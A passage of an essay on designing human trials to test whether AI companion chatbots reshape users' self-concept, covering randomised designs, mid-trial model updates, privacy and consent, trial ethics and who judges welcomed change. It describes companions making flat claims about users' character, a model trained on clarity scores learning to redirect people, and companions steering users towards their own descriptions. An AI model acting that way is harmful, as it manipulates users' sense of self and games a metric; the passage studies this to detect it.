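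Simulated users have no self to harm, so tests with them can score a companion's conduct but can't show whether that conduct affects people. That requires human trials, and logs from one trial wouldn't be enough, because users who ask "What am I really like?" will receive more claims about their character and may already be less sure of themselves. Researchers would have to vary the companions' behaviour at random, for example by having some make flat claims about users' character and others tentative ones. If the flat claims changed people more, developers would have good reason to count them in tests before release.

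Mitchell and colleagues would go further and use long-term measurements as feedback for training models. Using self-concept clarity this way would be risky, because a companion could raise its users' scores by confidently and repeatedly telling them who they are. A developer who rewarded clarity might therefore train the companion to redirect people. Rewarding tentative interpretations and openness to other people's opinions would be safer. An accurate simulation of how users change carries a similar risk, because a company could use it to find better ways of changing them.

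### When the model changes during the study

If a companion's maker updates it in month four of a six-month trial, a change in users' scores could come from the update or from long use. Researchers could avoid this by running a model they control and freezing it, along with its instructions and memory software. But by the end of the trial, the frozen version might behave quite differently from the companions people were using by then.

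Researchers could also let updates happen and enrol participants in stages. When an update arrived, some people would have used the companion for one month and others for five. If all of them changed that week, the update would be the likely cause. If people changed around their fourth month, whatever the date, length of use would be a better explanation.

The tests with simulated users could help apply trial results to newer models. If a new version makes as many flat claims about users as the version in the trial, and performs similarly on the other tests, its effects may well be similar. This would work only if the tests covered the behaviours that produce those effects, which is another reason to check them against human trials.

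### Privacy

Six months of Ruth's conversations would include her account of her divorce and her worst thoughts about her sister. Her former husband and her sister would also be in the data, though neither has agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people disclose more in free text than they expected to when they consented, and that removing names doesn't solve this. They suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device.

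For many of these measures, researchers wouldn't need the conversations themselves. Software on a participant's phone could count the companion's unqualified claims about that person and send only the totals. To check the software's counts, researchers would still need some participants to let people read selected conversations. Participants who know researchers are recording them may confide less, which would make the companion's influence look weaker than it is.

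Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people change what they share as a study goes on. This seems right for a trial in which participants can't predict what they will tell a chatbot. But it creates a problem if the people with the worst experiences are the most likely to delete their data. Researchers should at least ask to keep a person's questionnaire scores after she withdraws her conversations.

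### Exposing people to a suspected harm

Researchers usually justify a trial on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether the treatment helps or harms. That is true of companions, even though a trial would give hundreds of people a product that researchers suspect could destabilise them. The justification is stronger if the trial recruits people who already plan to use a companion, because most of them would otherwise have had the same exposure with nobody checking on them.

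Researchers could instead recruit existing users and randomly ask some to stop or to switch to a less affirming version. This would reduce a suspected harm without exposing new people to it. But losing a companion can be distressing, and people who have used one for a year may already have changed, so the trial would measure recovery from an effect more than the effect itself.

Either design needs an independent group with the power to stop the trial, and rules agreed in advance for when to contact a participant. One trigger might be a one-point fall on the clarity scale together with growing distress. Researchers would probably have to exclude people with a history of psychosis, so a reassuring result wouldn't apply to them. Researchers should also avoid instructing a companion to isolate or frighten anyone, since the trial is meant to study ordinary products.

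Participants should know that the companion might change how they see themselves. Telling them this could make them watch for changes and report more of them, so participants in all four arms should receive the same warning.

### Who should judge a change that the user welcomes?

The trial might find that Ruth's story has changed and that she is delighted. For the reasons given earlier, neither her January values nor her June values are enough to decide whether the change was good for her, so the trial needs other judges as well as Ruth. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, and her sister knows her well but may prefer the old Ruth.

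It would help to ask Ruth in January which changes she would welcome and which would worry her. In June she would read her earlier answers and explain any differences. A panel that didn't know which arm of the study she was in could then assess whether she can describe what led to the change, state the best case against it, and say what would make her reconsider. The panel wouldn't have to decide whether performing is better than teaching, or what really happened in her marriage. Some wise changes are hard to put into words, though, so the panel should not treat an inarticulate answer as proof of harm.

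Assigning companions at random could help show whether they steer users, which no single user's approval can do. Suppose a further trial randomly gives people one of two companions, one that tends to describe its users as devoted to others and one that tends to describe them as independent. After six months, each group has moved towards its companion's description, and nine in ten people in both groups say they have discovered who they really are. Because the groups were alike at the start, most of these people would probably have approved just as warmly of the opposite discovery if they had been given the other companion. Ruth would still be entitled to keep her new story, but a regulator could conclude that the companions were steering people and that users' approval was not evidence against this.
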